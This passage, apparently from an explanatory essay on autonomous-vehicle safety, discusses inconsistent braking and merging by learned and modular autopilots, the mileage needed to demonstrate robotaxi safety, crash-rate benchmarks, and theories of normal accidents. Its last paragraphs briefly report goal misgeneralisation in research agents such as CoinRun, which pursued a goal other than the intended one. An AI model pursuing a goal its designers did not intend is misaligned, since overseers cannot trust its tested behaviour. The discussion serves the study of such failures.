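All four learned systems did this in at least one type of scenario, compared with only one of the four modular systems. Learned systems could also respond to irrelevant details. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the junction, but when Li and colleagues added another car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both.

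In a separate braking test, seven of the eight autopilots needed different distances to stop from the same speed, depending on whether they had just begun braking or were already slowing down. A car braking at a steady 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. After 12 metres it has slowed to 27.5 metres per second and needs another 63 metres, so it should also need 63 metres if it starts braking at 27.5. Apollo needed 26 metres more when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware, another modular system, the difference was 22 metres.

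Testing how these autopilots brake from high speed therefore does not establish how they brake from a lower speed, whether they are modular or end-to-end. Li and colleagues conclude that, with present methods, testing can't provide strong guarantees about them. They recommend designing systems to behave consistently, for example by building each manoeuvre from simple policies that engineers can test separately.

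These results are limited because the autopilots were open systems in simulation, not Waymo's software, and many of the tests were deliberately close to the edge of what a car could do. Modular systems can also contain learned parts, so "modular" doesn't mean "written by hand". The comparison suggests that end-to-end learning makes inconsistency more common, but four systems of each kind are too few to establish how much more common.

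Older software could also pass its tests and then fail in conditions that looked easier. The Patriot system at Dhahran worked correctly just after startup but failed after running for many hours, and the failure didn't depend on any change in the incoming missile. The shield-collecting agent described earlier also behaved well in short trials and badly in long ones.

### Miles without a failure

If neither inspection nor a few severe tests can establish that a policy is safe, engineers need evidence from long use. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a failure. If the true failure rate is r per mile, the chance of such a record is

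chance of no failures = e^(−r × n)

If failures are independent and occur at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, so engineers who see no failures in n miles can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that robotaxis do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this estimate in 2016. A single death, even one that the robotaxi could not have avoided, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

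At two million miles a week, the rate NHTSA gave for Waymo in 2025, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over two and a half years. A large company could drive that far, but the calculation assumes that the cars, software and roads stay the same. If Waymo issued a new version every six weeks, each would cover only 12 million miles. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above one per four million miles, which is about 23 times the human rate. Most of the evidence from one version probably applies to the next, but there is no formula for calculating how much.

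ISO 21448 allows a manufacturer to use traffic statistics to set an acceptable accident rate, such as one in a certain number of kilometres, and then set a target for testing. Li and colleagues object that distance is a poor measure of what a test has covered. A car can follow another along a highway for hours without having to make a difficult decision.

Even a conflict may be a weak test of an autonomous car, because the car may avoid a collision by chance. Li and colleagues describe two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed, with a danger zone extending five metres on either side of the point where their paths meet. The cars can collide only if their distances from that point differ by ten metres or less. If the difference is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres, a car that ignores the other will still avoid it nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues prefer to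 count the conflicts that forced the car to adapt and record how it handled each one.

### Crash rates of robotaxis and people

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. To support a claim like this, analysts divide each group's crashes by the miles it drove. They have to compare similar roads, crashes of similar severity and crashes reported in the same way. Minor crashes are the hardest to compare, because a robotaxi's sensors can record a scraped bumper that two human drivers would never report to the police.

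The choice of human benchmark can change the result. The Gigaflow paper cites crash rates for American drivers in general and for ride-hailing in San Francisco, and the two differ 33-fold. Dense city streets produce more collisions than open roads, and ride-hailing data can include minor collisions that nobody reports. A robotaxi that crashed once every 100,000 km would look about eight times worse than people on the national benchmark and about four times better on the San Francisco one.

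Serious crashes are more common than deaths, so a fleet can gather useful evidence about them sooner. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about two deaths in 200 million miles, with about an 11% chance of causing none. If human drivers would have 40 serious crashes in the miles a fleet has driven, and the fleet has had two, that is a 95% reduction. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 82% and 99%. Small errors in the benchmark could not easily explain a difference that large.

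Koopman's objection to counting miles driven by older software applies here too, because a crash rate averages over many releases. A second objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive taxi driver. This objection matters more to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a careful driver than to a city estimating how many people will be hurt.

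Crash rates also leave out failures that end without a collision, such as the 24 closed-lane incidents. Even failures that cause crashes can go unnoticed in the average, as in the million-trip example. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, two of them in closed lanes. If a fleet of robotaxis has five over the same distance, all in closed lanes, it has 95% fewer serious crashes overall but two and a half times as many in closed lanes.

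The first figure is a good reason for a city to welcome the robotaxis, since there would be 95 fewer serious crashes. Given the second, road workers also have good reason to want the cars kept away from them until the company has dealt with closed lanes. A regulator can act on both figures by allowing the service and restricting where it runs.

### An old kind of failure or a new one?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents in 1984, after studying disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal there led to the shutdown of two pumps, a closed valve blocked the emergency cooling, and another valve stuck open. Operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the second valve was open, partly because its indicator had also failed. In Perrow's theory, such accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact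 in complicated ways and one failure leads quickly to another. His theory, which did not address learned policies, implies that accidents become more likely as a system becomes more complex and harder to understand.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software and safety, gives broken parts an even smaller role in accidents. According to *System safety engineering* (2014), a summary of her argument, engineers misunderstand modern technology if they think of accidents as component failures. They need to analyse the whole system, including how its parts interact and change. On this view, a robotaxi that harms someone while every part is working is a familiar problem. Her approach also suits the Tempe crash, where the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the distracted driver can only be understood together.

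Scharre argues that complex hand-written programs can already become too opaque for their designers to predict, and that neural networks make this problem worse. Williams (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, similarly considers autonomous weapons more dangerous because they can do more harm, not because they fail in new ways. Macrae writes that autonomous systems may create new risks or amplify existing ones. He analysed 48 reports and other documents about the Tempe crash and sorted the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural ones. The same categories would apply to a chemical plant, although the technological risks would involve different machinery.

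The evidence mostly suggests that these are more extreme forms of old failures. The Patriot shot down friendly aircraft although no part was broken, the F-22s failed together, and Apollo braked inconsistently despite being modular. Learning from data makes a repair harder to inspect and probably makes success in one case a less reliable guide to the next. These are large practical differences because they undermine two of the easiest ways to check a machine.

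Goal misgeneralisation is a stronger candidate for a new kind of failure, though the clear cases so far come from experiments. An engineer could read the rules that the Patriot's designers wrote for choosing targets and find the mistake. The CoinRun agent's reward contained no mistake, and researchers discovered the agent's real goal only by moving the coin.
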